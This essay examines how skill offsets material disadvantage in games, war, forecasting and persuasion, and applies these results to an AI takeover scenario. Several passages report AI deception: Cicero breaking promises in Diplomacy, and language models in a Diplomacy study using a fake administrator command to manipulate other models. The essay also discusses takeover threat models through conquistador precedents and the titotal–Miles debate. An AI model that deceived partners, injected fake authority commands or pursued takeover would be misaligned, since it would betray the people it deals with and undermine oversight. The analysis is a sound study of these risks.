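In Stratego, information can offset lost pieces. Suppose Red's revealed 8 faces five hidden blue pieces: a 9, a Bomb and three weak pieces. If Red attacks one at random, it has a 40% chance of losing the 8. Blue can attack the 8 with the 9 and be sure to win. Red may have more pieces, but it can't use the strong ones safely, while Blue knows which fights to start.

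Information can therefore be worth more than a capture. In another game, DeepNash could have taken a 6 with its 9 but assigned that move zero probability, probably because it would have revealed the 9.

Bluffing makes the opponent's guesses worse. DeepNash once chased an 8 with a hidden Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent attacked it with the Spy, which beats only the 10, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 so openly that the opponent took it for a bluff, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

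Sokota and colleagues measured how much Ataraxos gains from better guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces. On their own rating scale, it scored 2,218 with its full search, 2,148 when they replaced the guessing network with one that assumed the opponent had moved at random, and 2,095 without any search. Good guesses thus seem to account for more than half of what the search adds, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

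In the same tests, the rating dropped to 1,733 when the search could depart freely from the strategy Ataraxos had learned in training. With that freedom, the search exploited quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents didn't share. The Leela odds bots also exploit a simulated opponent, but theirs makes human-like mistakes.

Players who faced Ataraxos said that when it was behind, it stalled and harassed them more than a human would, which some considered rude. They also thought it was unusually good at turning bad positions into draws or wins. This is some evidence that skill can overcome lost material, but nobody has measured how often the program recovered or how far behind it was.

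Hidden information also gives the weaker player more chances. Niemeijer got 15% of the points in standard Stratego. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, he lost to Ataraxos by 31 wins to 14 with 5 draws, scoring 33%. He had already played 50 Barrage games against a version without search, so he knew more about its habits. But Barrage is also shorter and riskier, and as in poker, a few large gambles favour the weaker side. Celsius1.1, one of the old programs that DeepNash played, often attacked early with a high-ranking piece. This usually failed, but it accounted for most of Celsius1.1's few wins.

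### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy has seven players, each of whom controls a European power just before the First World War. They compete for supply centres, the regions that sustain their armies and fleets. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. A unit can dislodge another only with support, which can come from another player's unit. Most of the bargaining is about who will support whom.

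Playing well against copies of itself is not enough to prepare a program for Diplomacy with humans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a self-play method with superhuman results in a two-player version did poorly against several humans, even when players couldn't talk. It had learned habits that didn't fit what potential allies expected.

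Their program Cicero, built at Meta, therefore stays close to human play. It combines a language model, trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games, with a planner that predicts what each player will do. The planner starts from the moves people usually make in that position after that conversation, then adjusts for self-interest. In each round of the calculation, it makes the probability of an action a proportional to

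τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose action a, Q(a) is the action's estimated value to the player, and λ controls how much weight human habits get.

Suppose people in some position retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.2 and retreating only 0.1. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, close to the human rate of 20%. With λ at 0.1 it is 40%, and at 0.01 it is almost 100%. This lets Cicero allow for a broken promise without deciding whether a message was a lie. If a player would gain enough from betrayal, the planner predicts it even when that player has just promised peace.

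Cicero then chooses a good response and picks actions to propose to the other player. The language model writes a message that matches this plan, and filters remove messages that make no sense or reveal too much. Cicero recalculates the plan every time it sends or receives a message.

In 2022 Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league without telling its 82 opponents that it was a program. It scored 25.8% of the points on average, compared with 12.4% for the humans, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its score was 1.8 times the 14.3% that each of seven players would get from an equal split. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, which may have helped hide its odd messages.

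Other programs play Diplomacy well without talking. In a silent tournament of 200 games with 62 humans, two versions of a program called Diplodocus ranked first and third (Bakhtin, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

### How much Cicero's talking helped

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero won by negotiating or by moving its pieces well. They ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them, which they describe as nearly always winning. But it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games even if every seat had had an equal chance.

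This time the participants knew that some of the other players were programs. They marked the messages they thought were lies, and recorded their planned moves before each negotiation so the researchers could see whether anyone changed their mind.

| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a commitment the sender broke | 0.76% | 1.5% |
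| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken its word half as often as they did. The rates of broken commitments are rough, because the software that detected them was wrong about half the time when it flagged one, and it missed betrayals of general alliances. Cicero was also only half as persuasive as people were. People lied to it more, marking 5% of the messages they sent it as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2% of those they sent each other.

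In a separate set of 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, with only some of them able to send messages. The most useful form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia. The games with humans included no comparison of Cicero with and without messages, but the low rate of persuasion suggests that Cicero beat the humans mainly with better moves.

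Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing examples such as a commitment Cicero never intended to keep. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with a human playing Russia. Both accounts can be right, because Cicero's messages usually match its plan when it sends them, but it changes the plan whenever it finds a better one. Even if it rarely breaks promises, the few it breaks can decide the game.

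### The danger of being ahead

The human who played Russia told Cicero it was now "obviously a threat to everyone". Being seen as a threat can cost a player the win in Diplomacy, though it would not matter in a two-player game. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. A player with 12 may be twice as strong as the nearest rival and still face armies from the other 22 if everyone else unites. Until the leader has a majority, the other players can always match its forces together, so the leader depends on them not cooperating.

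A strong move in Diplomacy may be a mistake if it alarms four neighbours, whereas a strong chess move is just as strong when the opponent sees how good it is. A Diplomacy player may do better to grow slowly or let someone else look like the main threat. Cicero was poorly equipped for this because it did not calculate how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models from mid-2025 each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better. The other players usually became more hostile to France as its army grew, but OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with them even when its army was large.

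Those good relations may have weakened o3's results. It had a clear lead in games without negotiation, but with negotiation it was barely ahead of another model, Kimi-K2, by a margin that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from powers it had befriended.

Looking dangerous can still help a Diplomacy player win. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to attack much more and stop leaving its units in place, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine. Weak opponents may fail to unite against a leader, just as weak chess players fail to use an extra piece.

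They also tested whether a player could repair its reputation. Mistral-Small ran all the other powers, which began as enemies of Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command from an administrator, ordering the recipient to obey, succeeded about as often as the best of these and improved relations more than twice as much. That trick is closer to the ring attack on KataGo than to diplomacy, and people would be unlikely to fall for it.

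*DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically for the version of Diplomacy in which players cannot communicate. The model played one power against six copies of another program and won 22% of its games, compared with the one in seven (about 14%) expected of a player equal to its opponents. The programs it faced included a version of Cicero without the search it normally uses.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

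In StarCraft II, two players collect minerals and gas and spend them on workers, buildings and armies. They act at the same time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes earn gold and experience, which make them stronger.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players in 2018, but many people complained that it won fights through bursts of commands no human could match. DeepMind limited a later version to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. That version reached Grandmaster, the top league for human players, in 2019.

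*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) says that AlphaStar learned in a league that included exploiters, programs trained to find weaknesses in the others and beat them. The professional Grzegorz Komincz still found a weakness in January 2019, when he beat a version of AlphaStar in a live match after losing five games to earlier versions. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time it turned its whole army round to chase them.

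OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against current and past versions of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's 2019 paper, reports that it beat OG, then the world champions, 2–0. It also won more than 99% of over 7,000 games in a public event called OpenAI Arena, although a few teams learned to beat it repeatedly. It reacted in about a fifth of a second, and both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

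Generals.io, a simpler browser game, avoids disputes about speed because each player gets one move every half second. The players see only the area around their own territory and try to capture the enemy's base. Straka and colleagues trained a program for a week on four graphics processors, and it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The humans still won 26% and 36% of their games, which almost nobody could do against a chess engine with equal material.

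### How an early lead grows

In a game with an economy, a player who is ahead can invest the extra resources to extend the lead, whereas a chess player can't use an extra knight to make more knights.

In Generals.io, capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 soldiers. The castle then produces one soldier every two turns, so one that took 45 soldiers to capture replaces them in 90 turns. The program's practice games lasted about 730 turns on average. A castle captured on turn 100 would produce about 315 soldiers by the end of such a game, or seven times the 45 used to capture it. Ordinary territory takes fewer soldiers, since a player needs to leave only one on an empty cell, and the cell gains another every 50 turns.

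The investment is risky at first. A player who has just spent 45 soldiers on a castle has a smaller army until the castle has replaced them, and an opponent who notices can attack.

Fighting can also increase a player's relative lead, as trades do in chess. Soldiers in Generals.io cancel out one for one. If a player with 60 soldiers fights an opponent with 50 and both lose 40, the ratio between their armies rises from 1.2 to 2.

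But growth also gives a more skilful player a way to catch up. Suppose one side starts with k times as much as the other, and each reinvests everything. If the poorer side grows at a rate g and the richer side at a slower rate h, the poorer side draws level after

t = ln(k) / (g − h)

If a player's resources grow at 10% a minute and the opponent's at 5%, a player who starts with half as much catches up in 14 minutes, and one who starts with a tenth as much catches up in 46. The catch-up time grows only with the logarithm of the starting ratio, so a starting disadvantage matters much less in a long game than it would if resources were fixed. If both sides grow at the same rate, the poorer side never catches up, and the absolute gap keeps widening.

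The formula leaves out fighting and limits to growth. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper that introduced the game as a test for AI, says a typical game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. A player with ten times the resources would attack rather than wait 46 minutes for the opponent to overtake them. Like a weaker poker player with more chips, the richer side should try to finish quickly, and the poorer side has to survive long enough for its better management to matter.

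### Computer opponents with extra income

StarCraft II has built-in computer opponents at ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat by getting extra resources or a better view of the map. According to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014), the "insane" opponent's workers bring back 40% more minerals per trip than any other player's.

This is a large handicap in a game where income compounds. If an economy normally grew by 10% a minute and the bonus raised that to 14%, the opponent would be almost 50% richer after ten minutes. Yet experienced players routinely beat these opponents, although nobody seems to have published their win rates. This is probably the most familiar case of skill overcoming a lasting disadvantage in resources.

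But the programs these players beat use their resources poorly. The 2014 paper describes them as simplistic and meant mainly to help beginners learn. They follow fixed rules and handle individual units badly in battle. A human beating one is more like a master beating a child at queen odds than an engine beating a master at rook odds.

Programs with modest skill can also beat StarCraft II's built-in AI when it is given extra advantages. *TStarBots* (2018) presents two programs that defeated all ten of its levels, including one with both full vision and faster harvesting. One program learned by trial and error, and the other followed hand-written rules. They played only one matchup on one map, and AI programs at the time were still far below professional players.

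General-purpose language models have only recently reached this level. In *JEV-Star* (2026), a system that uses GPT-6 for planning won two games against level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat. It then lost its only game against level 8, which can see more of the map. After five minutes, the system's army was worth 900 in resources and its opponent's was worth 1,525. One game can't show how much the extra vision mattered, particularly since the system was also slow to build its army.

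## Skill against resources outside games: war, forecasting and persuasion

Nobody can rerun a war with fewer soldiers on one side, so generals have no break-even ratings. The nearest equivalent is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. They relate the number of soldiers on each side to how well each soldier fights.

### Lanchester's laws

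MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the first law in a few lines. Suppose R red units and G green units fire at each other. In each unit of time, a red unit destroys r green ones and a green unit destroys g red ones:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only green can run out of units. Each side's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the effectiveness per unit to fight to a draw. Numbers are squared because extra soldiers add to their own side's fire and also give the enemy more targets to destroy.

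This square law assumes that every soldier can aim at any enemy. Lanchester's linear law covers fights where that isn't possible. In hand-to-hand combat, the extra soldiers have to wait behind the front rank. Artillery firing blindly into an area hits more soldiers when the area contains more of them, so each side's losses depend on both armies' numbers:

dR/dt = −gRG

dG/dt = −rRG

The same division now gives r dR = g dG, so rR − gG stays constant. A side outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to match its opponent. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient weapons and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

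*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that under the square law, an army can make up for poor fighting skill with a small increase in numbers. An army with 10% more soldiers than its enemy can match it even if each soldier is 17% less effective, compared with 9% under the linear law.

MacKay's main example roughly matches Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between the Soviet Union and Germany. Red has twice as many units, and green's units are three times as effective. Red wins with half its force left, because two squared is more than three. But if green can split the red army in two and fight one half at a time, green wins with 58% of its own force left.

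Splitting the enemy into N equal parts and fighting them in turn divides the enemy's strength by N. A side outnumbered three to one that splits the enemy into three this way must be three times as effective as the enemy, rather than nine times. Much of a general's skill consists of arranging such fights, and r and g do not include that skill.

### How well the laws fit real battles

Researchers usually test the laws by predicting each day's losses. They measure the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average daily loss. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), which proposes a rival to the square law, finds that the square law fits the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945 reasonably well but has an R² below zero for German losses at Kursk.

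Iwo Jima was an unusually simple battle, fought on a small island where the Japanese garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements. The laws fit larger campaigns badly. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fits the German offensive of 1944. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) concluded that the choice of law hardly matters, because all of them fit about equally poorly even with the best coefficients for each. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, says of the tests on these two battles that "they failed".

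*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews an attempt to fit the laws better to the Kursk data. Other researchers had divided the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending or withdrawing. This raised R² to about 0.8 for every law. But a model that ignored force sizes and predicted the average loss for each phase explained the losses about as well, also with an R² of 0.8.

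Pincombe and colleagues also found that a side's losses at Kursk depended more on its own numbers than on the enemy's. On days when the Soviets had a larger numerical advantage, they lost more soldiers for each German loss (a correlation of 0.70), whereas the square law predicts that they would lose fewer.

One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavy fighting. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this can explain the whole pattern, but the practice makes any battle hard to use as a test. The organisers of an odds match set the handicap in advance, whereas a general adjusts it to suit how hard he expects the fight to be. Also, from the fourth day onwards, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of soldiers they had in the battle.

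A more flexible formula replaces the square with an unknown power, which researchers estimate from the data. MacKay says the best estimates vary enormously from battle to battle. One analysis of a range of battles implies a power of 0.7, at which a side outnumbered three to one needs only 2.2 times the enemy's effectiveness to match it. Skill would then be worth more than under either of Lanchester's laws, but the estimates vary too widely to rely on this figure. Researchers also have to infer effectiveness from the losses, because armies, unlike chess players, have no ratings from earlier games.

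### Numbers and how armies use them

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle divided theories of victory into three groups. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) lists them as numbers, technology and force employment, which is how an army uses its troops and weapons. According to a review also titled *Military Power* (2005), Biddle considers force employment as important as the other two.

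According to Biddle, modern firepower destroys armies that stay in the open. To survive, soldiers have to disperse, use cover and move while others fire to suppress the enemy. Armies that can't do this have suffered more as weapons have improved, while battles between two armies that can do it have changed surprisingly little. Superior numbers may be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on whether an army has these skills. An exposed army doesn't last long enough to use its numbers, much as a child can't use an extra queen in chess.

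Lanchester's laws suggest that this skill is so valuable partly because it reduces the advantage of superior numbers. Troops who hide and spread out force the enemy to fire into an area instead of at targets. That moves the enemy's fire from the square law towards the linear law, under which numbers count for less.

*Biddle* (2006), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, points out that Biddle himself allows for cases in which numbers or technology overwhelm better force employment. He thought the American-led coalition's technology would probably have beaten Iraq in 1991 however the two sides had used their forces. The coalition was also better trained, so its victory can't show which advantage mattered more. This problem is common in real wars, since rich countries can usually afford both better equipment and better training.

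### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for cases in which a small group overcame a much larger one, and chose three from the early sixteenth century for AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade.

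*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* attributes the conquerors' success to better technology and to experience of diplomacy and war that their opponents lacked. Kokotajlo was answering a model of conflict he considered simplistic, in which anyone who wants to take over the world needs more power than everyone else combined, and so must either start as something like a major country or outgrow the rest of the world. The conquerors succeeded without doing either.

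He says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, which is an overstatement. Afonso failed to take Aden that year, so he never closed the Red Sea, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. He still achieved a great deal for a commander who was usually outnumbered and whose small home country was months away by sea.

Historians object that the Europeans did not do most of the fighting. Local allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army. The Aztecs ruled largely by collecting tribute from other cities, some of which were eager to change sides. The state of Tlaxcala had been the Aztecs' enemy for decades. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege. An epidemic had also probably killed the previous Inca emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

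The conquerors' own contribution is hard to judge from the surviving accounts. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, Gardiner notes that the Spanish chroniclers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. Chroniclers justifying their own conquest had little reason to give their allies equal credit.

Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, because his opponents in Asia were not newly exposed to European illnesses. He accepts that the allies were essential but counts recruiting them as part of the conquerors' skill. Cortés fought the Aztecs with local armies and soon afterwards sent them against neighbouring peoples. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force doesn't need enough soldiers of its own to conquer a country if it can use one part of the population against another.

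That is a reasonable point, but it changes what the cases are evidence for. The five hundred Spaniards joined an existing conflict and ended up in charge of the winning side, whereas an engine without a queen has to overcome a full set of pieces on its own. The game of Diplomacy is a closer comparison than chess. The Aztecs were like a leading Diplomacy player with hostile neighbours, and Cortés at first looked like the smaller threat.

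The Spaniards were also no more intelligent than the people they fought. Their advantage came partly from knowing things their opponents did not. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before he read further, Kokotajlo gave only a 65% chance that he would conclude the Aztecs hadn't considered that Cortés might kidnap their emperor. Pizarro used the same method on the Inca emperor thirteen years later, and like the ring attack on KataGo, it worked again against an opponent who had never seen it.

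Three successes can't show how often such attempts work, because a success rate also has to count the failures. In 1528, for example, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four survived. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

### The argument that most tasks are not like chess

Engines can give grandmasters a knight because humans play chess far below the best possible level. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such a large gap is unusual. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those people work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest.

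Narayanan's slides distinguish three kinds of limits on human ability. In chess, the limit is computational, because a person can't examine enough moves. In writing, it is intrinsic to the task. In medical research, it is missing knowledge that has to come from experiments. A machine that calculates faster overcomes the first limit but not necessarily the other two.

They argue that some forecasting error is unavoidable because some events depend on so many small accidents that nobody could predict them reliably. The best human forecasters may already be close to the lowest error possible.

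The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, shows what this means. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on skill. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 70% averages 0.21, the lowest average possible, and someone who says 60% averages 0.22.

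Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence that the takeover argument depends on. People extend their abilities with tools, which will include AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They care instead about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and want policy to concentrate on that. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this view, along with their expectation that AI will spread slowly.

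### How much room is there above human forecasters?

Nobody knows where the limit is. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares it to weather forecasting. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather on a particular day six months from now, but forecasts for six days ahead are much better than they were in 1990.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tries to estimate the limit of forecasting accuracy. He first cites an older study of American football in which prediction markets barely beat simple statistics. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the markets improved on that by only 0.04. But leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched, which makes games harder to predict. On the website Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters improve on 0.25 by 0.13. That leaves an error of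 about 0.12, an unknown part of which is irreducible.

Alexander then uses a different scale, on which an average person scores 0, Metaculus's professionals score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He asks how high AI would score if it improved on people by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before them. Three comparisons give limits of 56, 65 and 85. If a prediction market puts the chance of an event at 50% and the event happens, forecasters at those levels would on average have put it at 54%, 56% and 62%.

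The highest estimate comes from chess odds. Alexander says a one-pawn handicap was once enough for the best humans to beat the best engines, that engines can now give 2.4 pawns, and that top humans must therefore be about three pawns short of perfect play. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the handicap an engine can give also depends on the clock and on how well the engine exploits human mistakes. Alexander also reports a claim from the AI model Fable that no program could ever win after giving up a queen, but Leela had already beaten a grandmaster that way at blitz.

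### Forecasting results in 2026

Human forecasters were ahead of AI at the start of 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) launched a continuing comparison of the two and projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which combines 11 analyses by Metaculus, says the professionals had won all four quarterly comparisons by a large margin and still beat individual AI systems in May.

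In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, people selected for exceptional accuracy, on its ForecastBench test. The difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. On 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

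Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputed the July finding. Its *Not So Fast* argues that questions about Messi's World Cup goals and July temperatures are problems to solve with sports databases and climate records. The company's clients ask about new political situations for which there is little data. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the distinction matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitics.

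Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different problem. Many ForecastBench questions come with the current market price, so forecasters can do well by copying it. By August, ForecastBench had ranked 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. An AI system and the superforecaster median came closest.

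Equal scores on this test could therefore mean that both are about as good as the market. They fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that skilled forecasters reach a common limit, but they don't show that a better forecast is impossible.

Trading profits are a stricter test because a trader has to beat the market price. One developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. In a fair game, the chance of multiplying a stake that many times is at most one in 55,000. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so luck alone could produce a few such fortunes. Another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on $100,000 after June, but over too short a period to prove much.

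The systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of work they can do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author has worked with Preseen, says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The article still treats tournament wins as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head comparisons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It put the chance at 7%, compared with 8.8% from a rival AI and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. The forecasts agree closely, but nobody will know for years whether any of them was right.

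AI is also weak at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind the best people at these. Anyone planning a campaign or a war needs this kind of forecast, because they have to predict what will happen if they act.

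The 2026 results refute the idea that AI would remain clearly worse than skilled individuals, but not the essay's actual prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams. The Metaculus Cup ranked entrants on a mixture of subjects, and two humans still finished in the top five. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, describes the essay's predictions on forecasting and persuasion as already false or about to become so. For forecasting, it is more defensible to say that the prediction is about to become false than that it already is. If AI keeps improving at the same rate, the question should be settled fairly soon.

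The comparison with human teams may become harder because the best human forecasters already use AI to gather information. A team that mostly accepts an AI's answer will do about as well as the AI, which would support the prediction without showing that the people contributed anything.

### Persuasion against debaters and fundraisers

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinions, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved them.

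| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before the last test, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This training produced no statistically significant improvement in their results. No individual debater's estimated effect was significantly above the AI's average.

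Hackenburg and colleagues then in effect gave the AI a time handicap. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. This is probably the closest thing to an odds match outside games, because it measured a handicap at which the two sides break even. The AI's speed, like an engine's hardware, could count as either intelligence or a resource.

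The AI's speed let it make about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness. The accuracy of the claims mattered much less, and participants could hardly judge it.

The rules may have exaggerated the gap. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers might also do better in person. The participants were strangers who had volunteered for paid surveys, so the result may not apply to people who are suspicious or who already trust someone else.

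None of this directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because participants gave up nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. The fourth experiment comes closer, because participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

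Giving away a pound is only slightly against a person's financial interest, and many people want to help children. This is very different from persuading an engineer to hand over a password or an official to ignore a warning. The study contradicts the broader idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text, but it barely tests the narrower prediction.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, about ten months after the typical conversation about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

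### Predictability and the number of decisions

A small advantage in forecasting can still be worth a lot to someone who can use it often. Take Alexander's lowest estimate, in which the best possible AI gives an average of 54% to outcomes that the market puts at 50%. If the AI's probabilities are accurate and it always disagrees with the market by the same amount d, that average is

0.5 + 2d²

so d is about 14 percentage points. The AI would put each event at 64% or 36%, and would win 64% of its bets at even odds. After 100 independent bets of equal size, it would be ahead more than 99% of the time. Poker shows the same effect of repetition on a small edge. But if the market's 50% is already the true chance, d is zero and no number of bets will help.

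In the other cases too, the value of skill depends on how much the more skilled side can predict and how often it can act. Cortés staked everything on a few decisions whose results he could not have known, and others who did the same died. A general who can fight an enemy one part at a time makes more decisions, with less at stake in each. Predictions get worse the further ahead they look, which is why some people expect AI to have less of an advantage in long-term planning.

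In persuasion, the number of opportunities depends on how many people a persuader can reach. Hackenburg and colleagues note that reach usually varies far more than the effect of each message. In their charity experiment, the canvassers would have had to talk to about 3.2 times as many people as the AI to raise the same amount. They could easily do that if the AI were limited to one conversation at a time, but it can hold thousands at once if the operators of the computers and messaging services allow it.

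## Arguments for and against applying odds results to a conflict with AI

titotal and Robert Miles both compare a conflict with an AI to a game of chess, but Miles's amateur has equal material and titotal's has an extra queen. As titotal quotes him, Miles relies on the difference in skill alone: "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replies that people might have something like the extra queen over a rogue AI (one that acts against the people who run it) if they caught it early. They could combine the world's armed forces against it while it still relied on them for electricity and computers.

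titotal also thinks that Miles's reasoning proves too much. If a clever enough player can always find a plan that makes up for missing resources, Stockfish should obviously have won at queen odds, yet it lost nine games out of ten. He concludes that any task becomes too difficult at some level of disadvantage, whatever the intelligence of the player. He adds that people might defeat a very intelligent rogue AI with the help of a less intelligent one that they can control.

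The particular example titotal used is out of date. Kaufman's break-even estimate for the Leela queen-odds bot at blitz suggests that titotal could expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against it. His general argument still holds, because he could ask for more pieces, but his games against Stockfish no longer show how many he would need.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* argues that many people overrate structural advantages and recommends playing a few games against Leela to correct this. It says the games feel like playing while tired. The human keeps blundering, and the occasional win doesn't seem difficult, but Leela usually overcomes its huge disadvantage. A friend told the author that a conversation about Leela had helped them understand the risk from AI. This is a claim about intuition. People who expect an extra queen to settle the game find that it doesn't, and may then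 be less sure that an army would settle a conflict.

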